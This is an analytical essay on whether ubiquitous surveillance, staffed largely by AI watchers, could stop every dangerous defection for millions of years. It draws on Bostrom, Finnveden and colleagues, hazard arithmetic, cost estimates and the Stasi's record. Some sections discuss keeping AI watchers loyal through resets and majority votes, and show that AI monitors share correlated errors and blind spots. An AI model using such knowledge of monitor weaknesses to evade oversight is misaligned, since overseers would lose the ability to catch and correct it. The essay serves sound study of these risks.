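# Whether ubiquitous surveillance could catch every defection by people and AI agents forever

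## The claim that everyone could be watched forever

Ubiquitous surveillance means watching everybody all the time, closely enough to stop a forbidden act before it does harm. No government has achieved this. A few philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether future technology could make it possible, and how long a government with it might last. Some conclude that a world order with enough watchers could find every secret weapons project, rival organisation or breakaway settlement, and so could last for millions of years.

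That conclusion rests on two arguments. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that humanity may one day invent something so destructive and so easy to use that only near-total surveillance could protect it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), argue that advanced AI would allow an institution that already dominates the world to keep dominating it more or less indefinitely. Neither the need for surveillance nor the durability of a dominant institution would establish the other.

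A school exam illustrates most of the terms. The invigilator is the enforcer, who watches and acts on what she finds. A candidate who cheats commits a defection. On the scale of the world, a defection is a forbidden act that could end the enforcer's control, such as secretly building a weapon of mass destruction or a rival power. Secession is defection by leaving the enforcer's reach, for example by founding an unauthorised settlement in space. In the exam, a candidate would secede by slipping out to finish the paper in an empty classroom. A miss occurs when the invigilator fails to spot a cheat in time, and a false alarm occurs when she removes an honest candidate. The base rate is the share of candidates who are in fact cheating, and it affects how often her suspicions are correct. With two cheats among 200 candidates, an invigilator who wrongly suspects one honest candidate in twenty will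 accuse about ten innocent people and, at best, two guilty ones. Unlike cheating in an exam, which a school can still correct a week later by cancelling the mark, a defection that causes an epidemic cannot be undone.

### Why surveillance might be necessary

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. To illustrate a black ball, he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough.

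Bostrom then considers several remedies for this world of "easy nukes". Szilard could beg his colleagues to keep quiet, but they would ignore him unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. The US government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the idea themselves. The government could also confiscate glass and batteries, but broken glass is everywhere and people would hide some of what they have. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities have been destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under informers, police raids and continuous digital monitoring.

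The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the story. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which is the one we live in, has three features:

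- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do what more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns.
- The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

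Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

The more a weapon destroys, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization to end within a few years, because only one such group has to succeed.

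Halting all invention instead would require policing inventive activity everywhere, and Bostrom counts the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He does recommend speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but this would only delay the danger if destruction permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. If a single person can destroy everything, safety requires that nobody be willing to do it. Across all possible weapons, Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing users would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a future weapon would take one willing user, a thousand or a million, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing users lowers it by about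 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possibilities span three to six powers, that makes a difference in about 5 to 10 per cent of them, which matches his guess.

Deterrence would not stop these people even if the police caught every perpetrator afterwards, because they accept the consequences. Controlling materials helps only when the ingredients are scarce.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means intercepting, with extremely high reliability, anybody who begins to prepare such an act. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a camera and microphone, and AI interprets the feeds. Global governance is needed because one state that refuses to watch its citizens could endanger the whole world, and because states can themselves be the danger. If whichever government strikes first will win, perfect control inside each country's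 borders does not solve the problem. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make such conflicts worse.

Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He says almost nothing about its downsides because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His argument gives one reason in favour of surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. It supports only a narrow capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns, which a state might build in advance and keep mostly on standby. Bostrom concedes that a standby system would carry its own risk of totalitarianism.

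Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Fire is unknown there, but a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the surface alight, and the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants knowing it, but it doesn't change the odds of a black ball on Earth. Nielsen calls the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. In an interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom judged that AI and biotechnology were still at least a little short of the point where they could destroy civilization.

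In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. Engineers build new technologies out of existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map future technologies and mark the dangerous ones before anyone reaches them. He also denies that the apocalyptic residual is fixed. Totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, so expanding surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death, and a fictional case can't be used to estimate the effect's size. By Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning, doubling the residual would raise the risk only slightly, about as much as halving it would lower it, but it would also double the number of plotters the enforcer has to find.

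### How an enforcer might last

In Bostrom's argument, surveillance and policing are needed only while the world is vulnerable. A period of vulnerability ends once somebody develops an affordable defence. If no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and the surveillance and policing can never stop.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach, which is why secession matters in this debate. Bostrom suggested that surveillance, "mind control" and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable", but did not elaborate.

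Finnveden and colleagues develop this idea in their study of lock-in, which occurs when some important feature of the long-term future is uncertain before a given time and far less uncertain afterwards. They start with why governments have fallen. Foreign armies invade, as they did in Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after twelve years. Leaders die and their successors think differently. Soldiers and officials join a coup or do not resist it. A world government would face no foreign states, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, would remove most of the other threats. AGI systems need not age, and an institution that runs on them does not depend on human soldiers or clerks who might desert it.

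The institution also has to preserve its purpose. Digital storage solves much of this problem. If the institution keeps several copies of its data and uses the version that most of them share, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. It could store whole minds this way and start up a fresh copy of the original whenever a hard case arises. An AI system's goals could still change as it learns. To counter this, Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting the system to a tested state, having it supervised by AI systems with less exposure to whatever caused the change, and taking majority votes among many copies.

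The last part of the argument is surveillance. A dominant institution could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and in the extreme case could assign one to watch each person constantly. The watchers would have to prevent weapons of mass destruction, the rise of a rival of comparable strength, and unauthorised departure into space. They would make mistakes, but a serious attempt to bring down the whole institution would probably take many steps that could clearly be dangerous, and the institution could adapt after each mistake it noticed.

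This reasoning is most convincing for a rebellion or a rival army and weakest for the case that worries Bostrom, a weapon that takes few steps and leaves nobody to adapt afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues grant that preventing worldwide destruction might require extensive surveillance, but reply that any civilization would have to accept that surveillance to survive, whether or not it was locked in. They say their main uncertainty about this part of the argument is cybersecurity, since a centralised world might be open to attacks that a decentralised one would survive.

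The conclusion depends on a good many conditions:

- AGI exists, and its makers have solved the alignment problem, that is, they can get AI systems to pursue the goals they intended. Systems of roughly human ability would do.
- The systems stay loyal for as long as the institution lasts, or others catch the drift before it spreads.
- The institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The authors suppose that a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up, and do not predict that they will.
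- No AI outside its control is much more capable than the watchers, who might otherwise fail to understand what they were looking at. The institution may have to ban better AI than its own.
- It wants to last, and will give up growth and new ideas if these threaten its stability.
- No alien civilization arrives.

They claim only that such an institution is feasible. They consider the arguments about storing goals and fending off outsiders solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no decisive objection but cannot rule out every source of change. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

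### Why the length of time matters

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a reason to doubt that a million years is close enough to forever. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. In his historical example, early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over it. According to Assadi, three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or an advantage of defence over attack so large that communities can ignore their competitors. The probability of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the probability that all three are missing.

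A world government helps only while it exists. Assadi points out that one that lasted a million years and then broke up into competing states would have ruled for a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth can no longer support life. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that all eukaryotic life, including every plant and animal, will die out in one to two billion years. A million years is 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of that time. If civilization spreads into space and survives for trillions of years, it is a millionth or less.

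The two papers therefore judge the same reign differently. Finnveden and colleagues count values as locked in if they hold for millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is, whereas for Assadi such a reign only delays the competition. A finite reign might still prevent later competition if it lasted until competitors could no longer reach one another. Finnveden and colleagues mention a prediction that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will cut off all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that alone held such a cluster would have no outside competitors, but it would still have to watch its own population.

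### Three claims that need different evidence

That we may need total surveillance does not imply that it would work, or that it would work forever, though people can easily slide from one claim to the next.

The claim that the world needs ubiquitous surveillance is about weapons. It depends on whether a black ball exists, and on whether defences or narrower controls would be enough. The claim could be true even if no surveillance system were ever good enough, in which case the world would remain in danger.

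Existing systems offer some evidence on whether total surveillance could work for a while, which depends on sensors, computers, analysts and police. In 2019, Bostrom thought it plausible that a state making full use of the technology of the day could already handle a considerable part of the range of cases in which highly destructive weapons are easy to make.

For surveillance to work indefinitely, the watchers must never defect, evaders must never gain a decisive lead, and fatal misses must be so rare that none occurs even in a million years. Nobody can test a system for that long, so the case has to rest on arguments about mechanisms, and a good record over a few decades adds little to it. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year would probably get through fifty years without failing, but it would have practically no chance of lasting a million.

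## Deciding what must be caught and how rarely the enforcer may miss

The yearly chance of failure that an enforcer can tolerate depends on what counts as a failure. An enforcer that tried to catch every forbidden act, down to shoplifting and tax fraud, would fail every day, but hardly any of those failures would threaten its control. The much shorter list in *AGI and Lock-in* covers military power, departure from the institution's reach and possibly the spread of some ideas.

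### What belongs on the list

A rival could build up enough military power to hold out against the institution. It would need an arsenal to match an institution that had kept a very wide lead, and Finnveden and colleagues expect such a build-up to be easy to notice without much surveillance. A rival could also try to destroy the institution, but the attack would have to be worldwide because the institution would keep copies of everything important around the world. Emigrants could build up a civilization of their own until it became a threat, but the institution could stop worrying about them if it already held all the space that anyone could reach.

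The enforcer may not need to police ideas. Human regimes censor partly because soldiers who read dissenting material may refuse to shoot. An institution staffed by loyal AI systems has little reason to care what the population reads, and Finnveden and colleagues think it could probably leave ideas alone. They allow two exceptions. The AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, in which case the institution would have to keep those arguments rare. The institution might also have to suppress research into AI better than its own.

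The short list reduces what the enforcer must punish more than what it must see. Someone growing a pathogen at home may look from outside like someone making yoghurt, so an enforcer that cares only about the pathogen still has to look into both kitchens. It can watch fewer people when a weapon needs scarce skills. Bostrom points out that for the first few years after a discovery, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use it, so screening them would gain time. He also gives greenhouse gas emissions as a case where a few misses do no great harm, because the gases take time to build up and a state can penalise polluters afterwards.

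In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that an enforcer might not need to watch most people. Once AGI exists, he expects most new beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents could probably choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with subjects who endorse the regime, and would not need to watch those he knew for certain would never rebel.

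It would be hard to know for certain that the design had worked. If it failed in one citizen in a million, about 8,000 potential rebels would remain. If it failed in everyone in the same way, there would be no loyal majority to stop a rebellion. The dictator would also have to watch people born before the change and anyone able to create new people or AI systems to a different design. Designed loyalty could make rebellion much rarer, but the enforcer would have to inspect the designs as carefully as it had inspected the citizens.

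### How rare a miss has to be

The enforcer's hazard is the chance that it loses control in a given year, if it has kept control until then. When the hazard is small, it roughly equals the number of serious attempts people make per year, times the share that surveillance misses, times the chance that a missed attempt ends the enforcer's control.

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would produce roughly 10,000 attempts a year if each member tried about once a year. At that rate, a million years would bring ten billion attempts. Assuming for now that every miss is fatal, the enforcer's chance of missing any one attempt must be no more than about one in a trillion for it to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. Nobody knows the true number of attempts, but the allowed miss rate is very low for a wide range of guesses. With 100 attempts a year over the same period, it would be about one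 in ten billion. With 10,000 a year over only a century, it would be about one in 100 million.

No single detector is likely to be that good, but several mediocre ones together could be. If six checks each miss 1 per cent of plots, independently of one another, all six will miss only one plot in a trillion.

This calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. Suppose one plot in a million has some feature that gets it past all six. Ten billion attempts would then include about 10,000 such plots, or one a century. Adding a seventh check with the same weakness, or making each of the six a hundred times better at catching ordinary plots, would not stop any of these plots.

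### Checks that fail together

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a common cause failure as one in which a single event or cause makes two or more components fail. Its guidance distinguishes redundancy from diversity. Redundancy means having spares so that the plant stays safe when one item breaks. Diversity means using systems that do the same job but differ enough to make a joint failure less likely. In surveillance, six copies of the same camera software provide redundancy, while a camera, a chemical sensor and an informer together provide diversity. Even diverse systems can fail together if they all report to the same corrupt official.

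AI watchers would probably share many weaknesses, at least if they resembled recent models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and warns that AI overseers may make more similar mistakes just as people come to rely on them more.

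AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three companies' models on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Asking all three models is therefore only slightly more informative than asking one. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

For an enforcer, how often every watcher is wrong at once matters more than whether two watchers give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides data on this from exam questions, though answering them is a different task from spotting a plot. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so all fifteen were wrong on 1.6 per cent, or about one question in 60. If the models' errors were independent and each model got half the questions wrong, all fifteen would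 be wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

A majority vote of the fifteen was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model, which scored 90.5 per cent. This is a problem for *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies on majority votes. Finnveden and colleagues accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware errors, since a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once. An enforcer could instead investigate whenever any one watcher raised an alarm. It would catch more plots but also investigate more false alarms, and it would still miss any plot that every watcher missed.

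Ruling out a shared weakness by testing would be very hard. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on the safety of permanent settlements in space, uses the standard rule that after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An enforcer would therefore have to stage about three trillion plots and catch every one to show that it missed fewer than one in a trillion. It could simulate plots quickly, but whoever wrote the simulations might overlook the same things as whoever designed the checks. The enforcer would need about 30,000 years without a failure to show from its record alone that its risk of failure was below 0.01 per cent a year.

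### Why the hazard has to keep falling

Even a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year is far too high for an enforcer meant to last. It would survive for 10,000 years on average, but its chance of surviving for a million years would be less than 1 in 10⁴³.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out what it would take for anything to last forever, whether a species, a civilization or the data on a hard drive. If the yearly risk stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of lasting forever is zero. The risk has to fall fast enough that the sum of the risks over all years is finite.

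The chance of surviving a run of years is the product of the chances of surviving each one. When the hazards, or yearly chances of failure, are small, that product is close to e<sup>−H</sup>, where H is the sum of the hazards. If H grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero, but if H levels off at 0.1, the chance levels off at about 90 per cent.

Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year and shrinks by a tenth every year after that, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent. The hazards over all future years add up to 10 per cent, so the enforcer has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. In Eubanks's terms, it faces ten "years at risk", because the whole infinite future is about as dangerous as ten years at the initial level. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, gives the general rule that the probability of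 surviving indefinitely is positive if the cumulative hazard stays finite. Statisticians sometimes call this probability the cure fraction.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same series, with centuries in place of years, to explain what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk to humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. Michael Aird's forum post *What is existential security* collects the relevant passages from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord treats the total risk over the whole future as a budget that humanity must share among generations. He thinks the risk could keep falling without ever-increasing effort, because some work, such as building institutions that study the dangers, lowers the risk in every later century, and because there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to discover.

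Aird adds that the risk does not have to keep falling forever if the future is finite. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years. An enforcer could meet the same standard for missed defections and still not provide existential security, because it could create a dystopia from which humanity can never recover, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

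The enforcer would not need a tiny hazard at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to secure stability for a few centuries. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, leaders who are very likely to keep power for ten years use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

That pattern is not quite enough to keep the leaders in power literally forever. Suppose they run a 1 per cent risk of losing power in each period, however long it is. A million years ends in the 17th period, and they have an 84 per cent chance of surviving all 17. A trillion years ends in the 37th, and their chance of surviving all 37 is 69 per cent. But the number of periods has no limit, so their chance of still being in power keeps falling towards zero. To last forever, they would also have to reduce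 the risk in each successive period.

| Hazard | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a trillion years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% every year | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| One in 100 million every year | 99% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% per period, in periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on | 84% | 69% | 0 |
| 1% in the first year, shrinking by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% |
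| The same, plus a constant one in a million every year | 33% | practically 0 | 0 |

The last row shows how much a small constant risk matters. Eubanks illustrates this with hard drives that each have, say, a 50 per cent chance of failing every year. If the owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, the data have about a 29 per cent chance of surviving forever, as long as the drives fail independently. With any constant chance of an event that destroys all the drives at once, such as a comet strike, the data's chance of surviving forever falls to zero.

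Backups of this kind would protect the enforcer's records and AI systems, but they would not stop a rival from arising. If a secret project succeeded anywhere, the enforcer would lose its monopoly on power, even with every copy of its data intact.

### The odds against the plotter

Finnveden and colleagues expect a serious attempt to take many steps, which would give the enforcer more chances to catch it than the single event assumed so far. If a plot takes 20 steps and each carries an independent 50 per cent chance of exposure, only about one plot in a million escapes notice. At 75 per cent per step, about one in a trillion does, which is the target. Watchers who often miss single acts could therefore still catch almost every long conspiracy.

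At 10,000 attempts a year, a miss rate of one in a million would still let through an average of one plot per century. The steps may also not be independent. A plotter who has found a place that the watchers cannot see will probably stay hidden there for all 20 steps. If one plotter in 1,000 has found such a place, roughly one in 1,000 will escape, however long the plot. Short plots are also much harder to catch. With three steps and a 50 per cent chance of exposure at each, one plot in eight succeeds. To reduce that to one in a trillion, the enforcer would have to catch 99.99 per cent of the steps.

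The enforcer also lowers its hazard, as it needs to, each time it notices a weakness and permanently removes it. Fixing weaknesses quickly helps. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers two independent machines that each fail about once in ten years. Both will be down at the same time about once in 2,600 years if a repair takes seven days, and about once in 18,000 years if it takes one day.

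Such repairs depend on somebody noticing the fault. An operator soon notices a camera that has gone dark, but a classifier that has never been able to recognise a certain kind of plot shows no change that would reveal the fault. The enforcer may discover that weakness only when somebody exploits it, which is too late if the plot is fatal. Plotters, like the enforcer, can also learn from failed attempts.

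*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checking whether rival states are keeping an agreement on AI, argues that anyone who has to cheat in secret is caught if he fails to stay hidden even once. This reverses the common saying that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once, which holds for an open attacker who can try as often as he likes. The draft cites a rule from Aumann and Lindell's work on cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a government would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain, a detection chance of a little over 10 per cent should deter it. Secret projects also take time, so the risk of discovery accumulates. A project with a 1 per cent risk of discovery each day has only about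 a 5 per cent chance of staying secret for 300 days.

This is a good argument about governments, companies and anyone else with a lot to lose. Deterring them reduces the number of attempts, so the enforcer can tolerate a higher miss rate. But the threat of being caught does not deter the apocalyptic residual, and catching one of its members leaves the others as dangerous as before. The enforcer has to expose every plotter, year after year, and fails if even one stays hidden until their plot is complete.

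### Whether one miss would be fatal

These figures assume that every miss ends the enforcer's control. If only one miss in 1,000 did, the enforcer could miss one plot in a billion instead of one in a trillion.

In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive. He wrote that many people in the technology world believed they were and pointed to guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago.

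Hanson also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, a nuclear weapon was about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do. A reader of Hanson's post objected that a thief does not have to pay what a weapon cost to build.

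Bostrom's argument is about what a future technology might do and does not depend on a trend. If an invention made it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill may be roughly equally likely to be a million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone alive. His threshold for the devastation of civilization is about 1.2 billion deaths. A single attacker who could kill everyone would pass that threshold, and one who could kill a billion would come close. With the three weaker weapons, it would take about 12, 120 or 1,200 successful attacks. An enforcer facing one of those weapons would therefore have time to notice its misses and respond, though perhaps not long if there were 10,000 attempts a year.

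Hanson's evidence and Bostrom's argument are compatible. A flat trend in the damage done by small groups shows that earlier inventions did not give those groups the means of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons are the best example, since they made states far more powerful but remained too expensive for anyone else. But Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment illustrates that we were lucky they were so expensive.

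Hanson asked for a data series, but Bostrom's view in 2026 that the danger had not quite arrived is an expert's judgement. The historical record can't settle the matter either. No small group has devastated civilization in the eight decades since 1945. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of years), this shows only that the hazard has been below about 4 per cent a year. That limit is consistent with a negligible danger or with one that would probably end civilization within a few decades. It also assumes that the hazard has stayed the same while the technology changed.

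Finnveden and colleagues note that a pandemic would not threaten an institution that ran on AI and did not depend on human workers. Such an institution could stay in power even if everyone died. A cyberattack could bring it down, even one that killed nobody. An enforcer whose only goal is to stay in power therefore needs its lowest miss rate for attacks on its own computers and for emerging rivals. One meant to protect people needs an equally low rate for pathogens, which may take fewer steps to make and leave less evidence to detect.

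## Watching every person, and what it would cost

To stop people from growing pathogens at home, an enforcer needs to see inside every home. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would do this through a device that everyone wears. He offers it as an illustration of very intensive surveillance, not a blueprint, but he describes it in enough detail for a rough estimate of its cost.

### From the tag to the arrest

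The device, a "freedom tag", hangs around the neck and carries cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the range of ways a state might use it. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues, and forwards anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches the video, listens to the sound and decides what to do.

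The officer can use the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can also send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. Bostrom expects penalties such as arrest only in the small fraction of cases where the wearer carries on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where fixed sensors can watch them instead, as in most rooms and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not hide them, because the cameras would see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

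Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom also suggests structured transparency, in which the system runs only if several independent bodies all give permission, and each official sees only the information the task requires. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and is somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one.

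In one variant, members of the public replace the officers. The AI sends an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens, and if at least ten of them vote to investigate, the clip goes to the authorities. If the AI flagged one minute of each person's day, everyone would have to spend 100 minutes a day watching other people.

### What $140 would have to cover

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, a state could monitor the entire world population for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 figure is hypothetical, and he does not itemise it.

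In 2019, watching all of the world's roughly 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), slightly more than Bostrom said. At purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion and the share was 0.8 per cent. With about 8.3 billion people in 2026, the cost would be $1.16 trillion. That is just under 1 per cent of output at market rates, if output is a little over $120 trillion, and between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent at purchasing power. Some of the fall in these shares since 2019 is due only to inflation. Market rates are the better guide for chips and cameras, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power is better for officers' wages.

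*AGI and Lock-in* estimates the cost of a far more thorough system, in which a human-level AI watches each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues think that eight A100s, a type of AI chip, probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. Renting eight cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a year of watching would cost $87,600 for one person and about $700 trillion for eight billion people, nearly six times world output.

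To reach $140, the price would have to fall by a factor of about 626. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, the fall would take about 11 to 36 years, so the price could reach $140 sometime between 2033 and 2058. The researchers warn that today's kind of hardware is approaching physical limits, but expect AGI to speed up progress.

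An ordinary AI model that interprets video would be much cheaper than a human-level mind. Companies usually charge for such models by the token, a small unit of text, image or sound. Suppose the system examines one frame per second from a single camera, and each second of picture and sound comes to 300 tokens. A year of continuous recording is then about 9.5 billion tokens. Processing them would cost about $9,500 per person at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, or about $950 at 10 cents. Interpretation alone would fit within $140 only if the price were below about 1.5 cents per million tokens.

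| Arrangement | Cost per person per year | Cost for eight billion people | Share of world output of $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's target | $140 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9% |
| One video stream at 10 cents per million tokens | $950 | $7.6 trillion | 6% |
| One video stream at $1 per million tokens | $9,500 | $76 trillion | 63% |
| One human-level AI watcher at 2022 prices | $87,600 | $700 trillion | 580% |

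The enforcer could save money by screening everything with a very cheap program and passing only the most suspicious 1 per cent to a better model. At $1 per million tokens, the better model would then cost about $95 per person. But any plot the cheap program failed to flag would go undetected, because the better model would never check it.

Bostrom's $140 also has to pay for storage and staff. If each tag recorded one megabit per second, a year of footage would fill about four terabytes. Keeping all of it would cost about $60 at an assumed $15 per terabyte, though the enforcer could delete most of it within days. If an officer on $10 an hour spent one minute a day on each person, that would add another $60 or so. This staffing cost depends heavily on how often the AI raises false alarms. Only about $20 would remain for the tag, the network, the AI and the police who respond.

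Finnveden and colleagues do not need the price to fall to $140, because they expect AGI to make the world much richer and AI systems far more numerous than people. With 100 AI workers for every person, assigning one to watch that person would use 1 per cent of the AI workforce. This is a good answer for a world where AGI is already abundant, but they estimate that in 2022 there were only enough chips for a few million such watchers.

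One watcher per person also provides only one check. An enforcer that wanted six independent checks on everyone would pay at least six times as much, and more if it had to develop six unrelated kinds of AI.

Bostrom mentions a cheaper version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. If the list were perfect, it would contain only the 8,000 or so members of the apocalyptic residual, and giving them human-level AI watchers would cost about $700 million a year even at 2022 prices. Nearly all of the Panopticon's expense comes from watching everyone else because we don't know who those members are.

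### The Stasi's record

A week has 168 hours, so watching one person constantly takes more than four full-time workers. No state can do that for its whole population. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, instead relied mainly on informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.5 and 0.84 per cent of East Germany's population. Together, that was about one for every 75 people. At the same ratios, a world of eight billion would need 40 million employees and 67 million informers.

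Even this network did not cover the country evenly. Informers who actively spied made up 0.12 per cent of the population in some counties and 1.03 per cent in others. The district of Magdeburg had 8 per cent of the country's population but 17 per cent of the telephone conversations that the Stasi tapped.

The Stasi failed to foresee the strikes and demonstrations that swept East Germany in June 1953. The agency was only three years old and expanded greatly afterwards, so this failure is weak evidence about a mature system. The collapse of 1989 is better evidence, because by then the Stasi had a detailed picture of the country's dissident movements. Opposition still grew throughout the 1980s until the Berlin Wall fell, and within a year the state no longer existed. *AGI and Lock-in* implies that an enforcer with loyal AI police would do better, since its forces would not waver in a crisis.

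The Stasi also had to deal with people who wanted to leave. Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people, around a fifth of the population, left East Germany. The regime stopped the exodus by building the Wall and ordering soldiers to shoot at anyone who tried to cross the border. From 1962 to 1988 only about 0.1 per cent of the population left each year, and 6 or 7 per cent of those crossed illegally. In a country of about 17 million, that makes roughly 1,100 escapes a year, despite the Wall, the soldiers and the informers. East Germany could tolerate that many escapes, but they would be too many for an enforcer if each were a potentially fatal defection.

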